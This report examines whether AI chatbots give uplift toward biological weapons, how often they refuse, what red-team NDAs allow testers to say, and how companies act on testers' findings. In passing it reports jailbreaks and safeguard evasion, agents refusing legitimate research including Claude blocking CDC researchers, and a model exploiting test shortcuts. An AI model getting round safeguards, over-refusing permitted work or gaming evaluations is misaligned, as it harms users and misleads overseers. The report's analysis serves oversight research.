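The chatbots often did better alone than when novices used them. Many participants checked the models' answers against other sources, but they couldn't necessarily tell which answers to trust. If attackers learn to use the models better, or leave more of the work to them, uplift could increase even if the models don't improve.

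One result bears directly on the argument about public information. In a long virology task, novices did about as well without AI (58%) as with it (53%). The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the key method, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, AI would have helped mainly by finding that public paper and identifying it as the one to use, which is very close to what Esvelt and the others have been saying. However, the result is weak evidence because it comes from only one task and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

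The study has other limits. Participants knew whether they were using AI, and some had experience evaluating language models, which most beginners lack. They also only answered questions, so the study can't show whether anyone could have done the physical work. It does suggest that safeguards in 2025 were not much of an obstacle, since about 90% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them.

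### What "four times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues summarise their main result by saying that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The number is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Taking the rounded accuracies of 5% and 17%, uplift comes out differently depending on how one calculates it:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 17% − 5% | 12 percentage points |
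| Ratio of accuracies | 17 ÷ 5 | 3.4 |
| Odds ratio | (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) | About 3.9 |

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Novices gave 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones without AI and 17 for every 83 with it, so their odds were about 3.9 times as high with AI. The published figure is slightly higher because the researchers used unrounded results and adjusted them statistically. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87.

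The uplift is large by any of these measures, but "4.16 times more accurate" overstates it. The overstatement would be much greater for people who started out more accurate. Someone who was right half the time would reach about 81% with the same odds ratio, which is only 1.6 times as accurate.

A ratio can also be alarmingly high even when people still usually fail. In this study, novices with AI gave the wrong answer more than four times out of five. Suppose a project required five correct answers in a row, each with the same independent chance of success. AI would raise the chance of finishing from about 1 in 3.2 million to about 1 in 7,000. That is an uplift of roughly 450 times, but the project would still almost certainly fail. This example is simplified, since people working on real projects can retry a step or ask for help, and some steps are much harder than others.

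Such ratios don't include the time saved, the damage a successful attacker could do or the number of people who might try. Each also describes only the kind of person in the study, so a figure for philosophy graduates can't be applied to virologists.

### People who already have training

Kuhn and Palacios were both concerned about experienced people, but there is much less evidence about this group. Neither trial gave AI to trained biologists. Companies and their contractors have mostly asked specialists to use a model and give their opinion of it.

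The specialists' opinions, including those Anthropic collected on Mythos 5.1, suggest that the models gave real but limited help. These opinions are not based on comparing people who used a model with people who worked without one.

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 came closer to the experts' argument. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in conversation with the pre-release versions. The models tended to discuss ideas at a high level but withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the models helped novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from advice about obstacles, research directions and design tools. In one case, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, still unpublished follow-up study. A search engine could not have found that study, so the model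 was doing more than repeating publicly available information. However, the research was not a weapons project, and SecureBio did not compare the scientists' work with and without the model.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 conflicts less with SecureBio's than it first seems to, because the two covered different things. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic thought the model could plausibly help people with a basic technical background to pursue known kinds of biological weapon, but did not think it had crossed the company's threshold for helping experts to develop new ones. Anthropic was considering what the model could do without safeguards. SecureBio tested models that already refused some requests, and was concerned with more ordinary help than developing new weapons.

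Anthropic's assessment also makes the companies' replies to the Times less reassuring about the general risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply extra safeguards because they think their models might give meaningful help to people with limited training. The companies may still be right that a particular chat was harmless, but that isn't evidence that there is little to worry about overall.

### Is hands-on skill still the main barrier?

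Palacios's comparison with a Swiss watch is the most intuitive objection to the experts' warnings. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, so someone may still be unable to perform a technique that a chatbot has described perfectly.

The laboratory trial offers some support for the importance of tacit knowledge, since few participants finished and they found watching videos valuable. But another result suggests that tacit knowledge isn't the whole explanation. The researchers expected one task to be difficult because it relied on skills that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet far more people managed it than expected, even without AI. Participants struggled more with a task that required them to choose and design the right materials, and the chatbots often gave them wrong answers on it.

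The novices failed partly because they lacked knowledge, and models have become better at supplying it. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was outscoring the median expert on SecureBio's computer-based design tasks. Nobody has repeated the trial with a current model, so it is unknown whether this improvement would have helped the novices, but the barrier may now be lower than it was in the summer of 2025.

An attacker can also buy or borrow skill. The Star notes that scientists can already divide sensitive work among private laboratories, and that a chatbot can help manage the arrangements. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* says that the need for trained people, equipment, suppliers and testing remains an obstacle, but a weakening one. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and concludes that models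 can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. It bases this on examples of guidance, which, like Esvelt's transcripts, don't show that someone could follow it.

### How often do the leading chatbots refuse?

Dance cited a report on Google's weaker refusals but did not name it or give its figures, and it is still unclear which report he meant. The fullest comparison now available came out in July, three months after his article, so it can't be the same report. It also suggests that Google's refusals are weaker.

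For that comparison, Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, had 15 specialists write 542 prompts. They judged that a chatbot should refuse 398 of these to the general public and answer the other 144, which covered harmless biology. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused roughly 30% to 50% of the risky prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the reasoning versions of xAI's Grok refused about 65% to 80%.

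Across 52 models from ten developers, refusal rates for risky prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. These rates can also change quickly, so a ranking of chatbots from April is a poor guide to their behaviour in December. In the three months when the researchers were finishing their paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% after Google added a safeguard outside the model, and it still answered harmless questions as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer risky prompts over the same period.

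Google tightened its safeguards without obstructing legitimate science, at least on this test. That matters because companies often defend permissive models by saying that stricter ones would obstruct such work. Even the worst-performing model answered 75% of the harmless prompts, and most answered nearly all of them.

Deciding what to refuse may be harder in real research than with single questions. Wintermute (2026) and 15 co-authors tested AI agents on longer tasks, some taken from ordinary published research and others with a hidden hazard. The agents refused 7% to 74% of the ordinary tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, depending on the model and the software around it. Many turned down legitimate work at least as often as dangerous work. The Next Web reports a case outside testing, in which Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during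 an outbreak.

Refusal rates are also an incomplete measure, because they show how often a model declines direct requests, not how well its safeguards withstand a determined effort to defeat them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of reliably defeating the safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. Refusals can also be partial. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution, which resembles what ChatGPT did in its conversation with Esvelt about dispersal.

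Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's outer safeguards. None of the open-weight models tested refused even half of the risky prompts, and SecureBio estimates that such models are only about four months behind the best closed ones in capability. This complicates the idea of uplift, because if an attacker can already get an answer from a free model, ChatGPT adds little by giving the same one. OpenAI could then truthfully say that the information is available elsewhere, but that would not make the public any safer.

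### Evidence of actual misuse

The most detailed evidence about real users comes from the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company found and disrupted them between December and August. In two of them, researchers wanted Claude's help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses to study them. Governments and universities have supported such work for public health reasons, but it could also contribute to a weapon.

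Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are associated with significant research of this kind and routinely get around its access controls, but not as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude."

That gives some support to the experts' view of which users should worry the companies. These users were scientists, not beginners looking for a recipe, and they evidently thought Claude was useful enough to justify evading the controls. But people use chatbots for many things they could do unaided, and the cases don't show how much difference Claude made. The cases also come only from Anthropic's account of its own users. A company that looks harder will find more misuse, so five cases at Anthropic and none disclosed elsewhere would not mean that Claude attracts more misuse than its competitors.

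The Wall Street Journal's investigation and the arrest in Gujarat also don't show that a chatbot enabled anyone to do something they couldn't have done otherwise. But they make it hard to argue that only professional testers ask such questions.

### How well does the evidence support each side?

The companies' argument is strongest for complete beginners. The one large laboratory trial found no clear increase in the number who finished the work, and nothing in the published transcripts shows that a novice could have turned them into a weapon. But the trial used models from 2025, so its support for the companies weakens as newer models are released. The companies have given less evidence for their claim that the information was public. Google says its biologists checked, but it has not published the comparison. Even if every fact were public, the comparison would not account for the work of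 selecting and arranging them.

The experts are right that this work can help. Novices with AI have outscored specialists on difficult questions, and experienced scientists have found the models useful for planning. The further claim, that chatbots make a trained attacker substantially more likely to succeed, is plausible but unmeasured. Specialists are more confident than the evidence warrants. Bettelheim and Owens report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 specialists in national security, and 70% of them thought AI already made the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely, or would within two to three years. They considered help for less-skilled people and states the main threat, but the laboratory evidence is weakest for less-skilled people.

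Some of the remaining disagreement is about what to do before there is evidence. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layers of defence in place before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled weapons work, since by then it would be too late to prevent the first one. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that many scientists think the current measures are enough. A trial with trained biologists and a current model would reduce this disagreement, and the companies could pay for one.

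To establish what happened in Relman's session, someone independent would have to read the conversation and know which version of the model produced it, but Relman has agreed not to identify even the company.

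## What may a contracted tester say in public?

Relman's contract is not public, so outsiders can't check what it stopped him from saying. The nearest available material is a few "illustrative excerpts" from OpenAI's agreements with people and organisations that test its models before release, which the company published in November 2025 in an appendix to its article on external testing. The excerpts show how one large company words such agreements, but they are not evidence of which company hired Relman or what he signed.

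OpenAI has its outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them from revealing specified information. How much they can still say depends mostly on what the contract defines as confidential, and OpenAI's definition is broad.

### OpenAI's clauses

Most of the wording concerns a "Supplier," meaning a tester OpenAI has hired. Suppliers promise to keep secret anything they learn through the work about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research, as well as their own "Work Product." The excerpts don't define that term, but it presumably includes the reports, notes and saved conversations a tester produces. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester who thinks they are too strict can't show them to a reporter.

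A clause on research publications extends the secrecy to OpenAI's non-public models and their outputs, including any work the tester "created or discovered" by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. The definition includes "versions and snapshots" of models, so a launch lifts the restriction only for the released version.

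The same clause gives testers a right to use their work for research, academic publication, science or education, on three conditions. The use must not be commercial. It must not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission. And the tester must submit the work to OpenAI and get its written approval before publishing or otherwise disclosing it. The last condition limits that right considerably, since the excerpts contain no deadline for OpenAI's reply and no limit on its grounds for refusing. In the article, OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, a narrower purpose than the clause would allow.

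Suppliers may disclose information that is already public through no fault of their own, that they can show they knew beforehand, or that they got from someone else who was free to share it. A virologist who recognises the danger in a chatbot's answer can therefore keep lecturing about that danger, as long as the lecture doesn't reveal that an unreleased model described it.

The final excerpt is more generous. It lets most duties lapse two years after the disclosure of the information. The exception is trade secrets, which are, roughly, facts that are valuable because competitors don't know them and that their owner takes care to protect. Those stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt also frees information in a researcher's "noncommercial research or academic publication" if OpenAI approved it in writing or if it came from a version of the technology that the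 public can use. And it permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. (Some statutes may override a contract whatever its wording.)

The last excerpt in the appendix, which contains the two-year limit, probably comes from a different kind of agreement than the others. It refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party," while the others refer to a "Supplier," and it has its own list of exceptions. OpenAI doesn't explain who signs which agreement, so a biologist it hires as a supplier may have neither the two-year limit nor the exception for public versions.

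### Publishing a pre-release answer

Suppose a biologist working under these terms gets a dangerous answer from a pre-release model and wants to publish it before launch. The answer is confidential because it came from a non-public model, so the biologist needs OpenAI's written permission. Paraphrasing the answer or removing the pathogen's name would make it safer to print, but it would still be confidential. Publishing in an academic journal would require permission too, because the exception for researchers expressly excludes results from versions that OpenAI has not made generally available.

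Waiting for the launch removes only some of the limits on what the biologist can say. If OpenAI releases the exact version the biologist tested, that version is no longer a non-public model. But a supplier still needs approval to publish, and the promise to keep work product secret continues after launch. Testers also often work with versions that never go on sale, such as early snapshots and helpful-only models. The outputs of those versions can stay confidential long after a product with the same name is released.

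A tester could try to avoid the confidentiality terms by asking the public product the same question. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, which surveys companies on their safety practices, that evaluators may publish without its approval if they test the released model independently. Results from the red-teaming period remain under NDA or need prior approval. The contract is less clear, and OpenAI might argue that questions the biologist wrote on the job are work product.

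Even so, repeating the test shows only how the public version behaves. It can't show that OpenAI had seen the same answer months before launch, which matters more for judging the company's decision. The tester would still need permission to reveal that.

The two-year limit, where it applies, is long for this industry. If the biologist obtained the answer in August 2025, the duty would end in August 2027, several generations of models later. OpenAI might also argue that the answer was a trade secret because it revealed what an unreleased model could do, though the biology in it would hardly qualify.

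### Giving a newspaper a chat with the public product

These clauses would not apply to a scientist who uses a public chatbot in their own time, without an assignment, because the scientist is not learning anything through a job or producing work for a client. This would be true even if the scientist had consulted for the same company on something else. The chatbot's ordinary terms of use would still apply. Esvelt's conversations, as the Times described them, seem to fit this case.

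Sharing a transcript is harder to justify if the company paid for the work. Companies also commission tests of products already on sale, and a conversation from such a test is probably work product, so a supplier would need approval before giving it to a newspaper. A tester with the researchers' terms could point to the exception for public versions, but it covers only noncommercial research or academic publications. A newspaper article doesn't fit either category well, because a reporter writes it and the newspaper sells it. The tester may have taken no money, which would favor the exception. Informing the public is also arguably educational, which is one of the purposes in the suppliers' clause, but that clause requires approval anyway. The more natural reading is that the exception doesn't cover news articles, and a tester would be unwise to rely on the opposite.

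It would be safer for the researcher to first publish the results from the public version in a noncommercial paper, as the exception allows, and then discuss the paper with a reporter. By then the information would be public without a breach of the agreement. The researcher would still have to leave out anything dangerous, even if the agreement allowed its publication.

A tester who knows from confidential work that a certain kind of request gets past the safeguards could also make the same request of the public version and share the result. The chat would be free of restrictions, but the knowledge used to choose the question might not be. A company would struggle to prove that an experienced biologist had not thought of the question independently.

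### Naming the client

The published excerpts don't make clear whether a tester may name the company. They make the agreement's "terms and conditions" confidential, but that may not include the fact that an agreement exists, which some NDAs cover explicitly. However, OpenAI's list of confidential business information includes information about its suppliers, and the tester is one of them. A cautious lawyer would tell the tester not to name the company until it had spoken publicly.

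The company often discloses the relationship first. Sherwood News reported in 2024 that OpenAI lists the individuals and organisations that take part in its red teaming. A tester on the list can presumably confirm the relationship, but still can't connect the company to an unpublished finding.

Two of the OpenAI testers who spoke to Sherwood News let the reporter name the company but asked for anonymity because of their NDAs, so readers couldn't judge their expertise. Relman gave his own name but withheld the company's, so readers couldn't compare his account with anything the company had published about its product.

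Under wording like OpenAI's, a tester could not describe a non-public model's outputs even without naming the client, because the outputs themselves are confidential. But Relman may still have said only what he was allowed to. His contract may be looser, the company may have agreed to a limited account, or the version he tested may have become public before he spoke.

### Terms at other companies

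No other leading AI company is known to have published contract wording like OpenAI's. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI answered that it had not commissioned independent testing before release, so it had no terms to describe. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected several answers describing generous terms, including a commitment to reproduce an outside report without redactions. But it wrote only that it intended to share its model with the testers, and it would not name them, so nobody can ask them whether they really had these terms.

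In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for details of outside tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out stronger publication rights for one organisation with unusually deep access than for others. It is not known what an individual biologist on one of Anthropic's expert panels may publish.

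METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, is the organisation with the deep access, and much of what is known about testers' terms comes from its disclosures. METR (2026) described the NDA under which it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the terms of a pilot project with four companies, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives those of a later assessment. None of this work was about biology.

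| Work | The company's powers | METR's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI | Review and approve the report before publication | Publish freely whatever depended only on public information |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw without anyone being told | Publish the overall report without approval |
| Review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Redact non-public information | Disclose that redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |

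OpenAI took part in the pilot on fairly loose terms, but a few months later METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard NDA. So the terms depend on the project as well as the company. METR understood informally that OpenAI's reviewers would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But it also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

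A company's right to withdraw silently from the pilot could matter more than any redaction. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left when the findings began to look bad.

The pilot's publication terms are the only ones known for outside testing at Google, but the terms for people who test its models for biological danger are unknown.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses, can restrict what participants say in public more than ordinary testing does. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounties offered a reward for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat the safeguards on a set of dangerous questions. Participants had to accept an NDA covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI. The products were already on sale, and an independent researcher could have tested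 them and written about them freely. There is a good reason for the stricter terms, since anyone could use a working universal jailbreak until OpenAI fixed it. But that risk doesn't require participants to stay silent permanently about whether the safeguards failed.

### Trade secrets and launch dates

To test a model well, testers may need to see things a competitor would pay for, such as the model's unedited reasoning or the company's records of internal incidents. Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. If testers couldn't promise confidentiality, companies would show them less and the tests would be worse. METR, itself an outside tester, calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks.

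This kind of editing need not change a report's conclusions. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was missing from one of METR's reports after OpenAI reviewed it: some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. According to Sato, none of it affected the conclusions or the tone. Outsiders have to take that on trust, but they can at least learn from the list what kind of material is missing.

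Before a release, a company may also not want competitors or investors to know that a new model exists, when it will launch or how good it is. In a February post, METR (2026) described how it protects such information. It has six levels of secrecy, and the identity of a developer whose unreleased model it is testing is at the most restricted end. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," and to its maker as the playful-panda lab, even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They also learn not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model, since after a few such denials people could work out by elimination which model it has.

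All this makes sense before a launch, when news that a company has hired a particular tester may suggest that a model is nearly ready. After the launch, there is much less to protect, and OpenAI names outside testers in its system cards. If the product Relman tested was already out when he spoke to the Times, its launch date was no longer a reason to hide the maker's name.

### Accuracy

OpenAI's other stated reason for reviewing drafts is accuracy, and outside testers do make mistakes. They may not know that the company has since changed a safeguard, or they may mistake a helpful-only model's answers for the finished product's. A company is well placed to correct such errors.

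But a company can correct a draft without being able to block it. In the pilot, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask permission. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. A company that still disagreed could have published a reply.

Hiding the client's name makes reporting less accurate, because reporters can't ask an unnamed company, such as the maker of Relman's chatbot, to check the tester's account.

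### Information hazards

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*, which distinguishes several kinds. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and so can a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. Drawing attention to information that is already available can also do harm, because an attacker may not know which of thousands of published facts matter.

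That last kind helps explain why experts might refuse to publish a transcript even if Google was right that the information in it was public. Readers of the transcript would learn which information the chatbot had selected.

Information hazards justify secrecy with or without a contract. Esvelt, for example, held back some of his chats with public products. A method may stay dangerous for decades, not just until launch or for two years, so a tester whose NDA has lapsed would still have good reason not to publish it.

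It is also a reason that applies to details much more than to conclusions. A tester can usually reduce the hazard by describing an answer more generally:

| Statement by a tester | Likely hazard |
|---|---|
| "I judged the model's help dangerous" | Little or none |
| The broad type of task it helped with | Low, if the type is already widely known |
| The name of the agent and the reasons for choosing it | Substantial |
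| The full conversation | Potentially severe |

Each step down the table also gives outsiders more to check. If they see only the first statement, they have to trust the tester's judgement. They could check that judgement against the full conversation, but an attacker could use the conversation too. Relman told the public roughly what the second row describes. A company that wanted only to prevent misuse could let its testers disclose that much and require them to withhold the rest.

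### The client's name and the tester's verdict

Once a product is on sale, the best argument for withholding its maker's name is that the weakness may still be there. Relman thought the safeguards added after his test were insufficient, so naming the chatbot might have told an attacker which one to use. That is a reasonable argument for a delay while the company fixes the problem, but a poor one for permanent silence, since there are only a few leading chatbots and an attacker could try them all. Relman's stated reason for withholding the name was his confidentiality agreement, not this risk.

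Keeping a tester's overall verdict secret after launch is even harder to justify. A tester who says "I thought this model gave too much help, and I told the company so" reveals nothing about how the company trained it and gives an attacker no instructions. Before launch, the same statement would reveal that the model exists and is unusually capable, so the company has a commercial interest in delaying the statement. Timing is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it is the most troubling of the companies' reasons because a warning could do the most good before launch.

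METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a company can protect its secrets and still accept public criticism. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report and drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public facts from the later review, but readers still learned where the two disagreed.

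The companies could fairly object that one tester's judgment may be unrepresentative. Experts on the same panel can disagree widely, and if all of them were free to speak, reporters would probably quote the most alarmed. A company could address this concern by publishing the whole panel's scores, as Anthropic has partly done.

Another objection comes from Cotra (2026), who wants more openness. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is young and auditors have no settled methods to apply. Biology has better-established methods, but the argument still applies, because a famous scientist's verdict without evidence is also opaque. Biology also has more evidence that is too dangerous to publish. METR partly solves this by stating whether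 redacted material affected its conclusions, which tells readers how much they are taking on trust.

Even testers with a generous contract might not publish every unfavourable finding. METR had negotiated the right to publish without approval, but it says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the design of its pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A biologist who works alone and wants to be hired again has at least as much reason to be tactful.

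## What happens to a tester's finding inside the company?

A tester who isn't allowed to speak publicly can still warn the company, which can then act before launch. Relman's client added some safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient. Outsiders don't know who assessed his finding or what the company decided not to change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published a good deal about how they handle safety evidence, and a hypothetical example can show how those procedures work. Suppose a biologist testing a pre-release model concludes that it gave useful help in planning an attack with a known pathogen.

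### The report and its rating

The biologist writes up the conversation and rates the risk, perhaps on a numbered scale or as low, medium or high. This kind of form suits a single bad answer better than it suits Relman's experience, because what disturbed him was that the chatbot kept suggesting ideas he hadn't asked for. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the record-keeping would have to change as conversations grew longer and models began to use other software.

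Company staff then judge how much the result proves. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several ways a test can mislead, some of which are good reasons to give a finding less weight. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded successes that the model had gained by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The equivalent in biology might be a protocol that looks frightening but contains an error that would make it fail.

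The rating should also depend on how hard the tester tried. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, its experts built custom software to strengthen their attack and found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who spent an afternoon using only a chat window might have found nothing, and the company could have taken that as reassurance. OpenAI also warns that a tester with an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look more likely or more serious than it is. It recommends looking at the cost of each success. An attack that rarely works may still be worth trying if each attempt is cheap.

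A correct finding can also fall outside the company's rules for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on such risks, defines "severe harm" as at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Helping someone poison one household meets neither definition, although OpenAI says it has other safeguards for lesser harms.

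The imaginary finding does concern the right kind of harm. For its "High" level, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is demanding because the company can't dismiss the biologist's finding at this stage by pointing out that a rival's current chatbot gives the same answer.

### Does the answer break a rule?

OpenAI's staff next compare the findings with company policy. If a policy covers the answer, they decide whether the answer broke it. If none does, they choose whether to write a new policy or change what they want the model to do. Ahmad and colleagues accept that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is safe or acceptable.

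Some findings raise no such disagreement, because hardly anyone would want a product to do what the testers found. Testers of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, found a type of request that got past its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before releasing the system. Testers of GPT-4o noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI developed safeguards and new tests in response.

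Biology is harder, because the answer that worries a tester may be exactly what a vaccine researcher needs. Without disputing the finding, staff may come to treat it as a policy question about which answers to allow, rather than a fault that engineers must fix before launch. The company can easily put off a policy change until the next model.

### Repairing the problem or accepting it

If OpenAI decides to act, it can teach the model to refuse, put a filter around it, watch for suspicious users and ban them, or limit the riskiest functions to people it trusts. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company may argue that monitoring will catch a malicious user before the harm becomes unacceptable, even if the model sometimes answers a harmful request.

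This could explain some disagreements between testers and companies. A biologist who repeats a question and gets the same answer may conclude that nothing has changed, while the company believes it has dealt with the danger by monitoring accounts. The biologist may still be right, since monitoring works only if someone notices in time. Relman has not described the safeguards he found inadequate, so it is unclear whether his complaint was of this kind.

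OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. The group says it will try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is sensible for a business, but it favours narrow repairs over delay.

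At this point the group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This makes OpenAI more lenient when it judges safeguards than when it measures a capability, which it compares with the tools of 2021. OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

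Anthropic's website still has an October 2024 plan for repairing safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, the company would regularly update its filters using the results of outside red teaming, among other sources. If it could not immediately fix a new jailbreak, it would adjust the model's instructions, and people would review difficult cases. Anthropic described the plan as non-binding. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) currently commits it to keeping its protections against known kinds of biological weapon at least as robust as those it already has. That commitment covers the system as a whole and doesn't oblige Anthropic to fix each weakness testers report.

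OpenAI responded to outside criticism more openly in its gpt-oss review. It wanted to know whether someone with bad intentions could retrain the model to reach the High level in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Over several weeks, it gave outside reviewers records of its tests and details of its retraining method, and asked for structured recommendations. OpenAI says it changed the final retraining process in response. It listed the adopted recommendations in a research paper and the system card, and explained why it had declined the others.

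Those explanations let readers judge whether it was reasonable to reject a recommendation, which they can't do when a company says only that it considered outside feedback. OpenAI still decided which advice to take, and the reviewers were commenting on experiments that OpenAI had run. An argument about methods is also easier to publish than one about a dangerous answer. But a company could disclose that it had rejected a biologist's recommendation, and broadly why, without publishing the chatbot answer that prompted the recommendation.

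### Retests and automated tests

After a company fixes a problem, someone has to check that the fix works. OpenAI lists the time it takes to fix a known jailbreak as a possible measure of a safeguard's quality, and says it continuously red-teams its defences. Its framework does not commit it to bringing back the person who found the problem to retest it. This matters because that person knows what made the answer worrying and may notice that a slightly different question still produces it.

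Government institutes can more easily retest a company's models than individual biologists can. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards repeatedly from May 2025, and testers who return like this can check whether an earlier fix has held. A biologist on a short contract may see only one version of the model.

OpenAI also turns some findings into automated tests that it can run cheaply on every later model, so testers' work could protect users after the testers have left. Ahmad and colleagues report that human testers found gaps in how DALL-E 3 handled misinformation, sexual images and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' examples, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused the forbidden requests or adequately rewrote them.

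A test that reuses a tester's prompts may miss the concern behind them. A model may learn to refuse those prompts and still help a user who reaches the same goal gradually, over a long conversation. A test also becomes less informative if its questions end up in the training data. This has happened at Anthropic, according to a review of its August 2026 risk report that the company commissioned from one of its own Claude models. The review also criticized the repeated failures of a mechanism for keeping such material out of training.

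Automated tests carry particular weight at OpenAI. The company must run them on every model covered by its Preparedness Framework, and it sets in advance a score for each test that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Testing by human experts is one of several "deep dives" that provide additional evidence. If the automated scores stay below the set levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A biologist's finding would then depend on staff adding it to the group's report as a noteworthy observation, or on the group asking for a deep dive.

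### Who decides whether to launch?

At all three companies, the people who make the decision work for the company.

| Company | Date of the rules | Who decides | Role of outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025; still in use in May 2026 | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The Safety Advisory Group may ask for their opinion |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | They usually comment on risk reports; formal review is compulsory only in some cases |
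| Google | April 2026 | Internal governance bodies review the risk | Google consults them as needed |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI (2025) says that the committee, which the company announced in May 2024, can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. So a tester's warning could stop a launch even if the chief executive wanted to proceed, but only if it still sounded serious when it reached the board. By then, staff would probably have summarised it at least twice, once for the advisory group and again for the company's leaders.

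OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it published the newer governance document on 28 May. It had said it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, so its latest launches may follow different rules.

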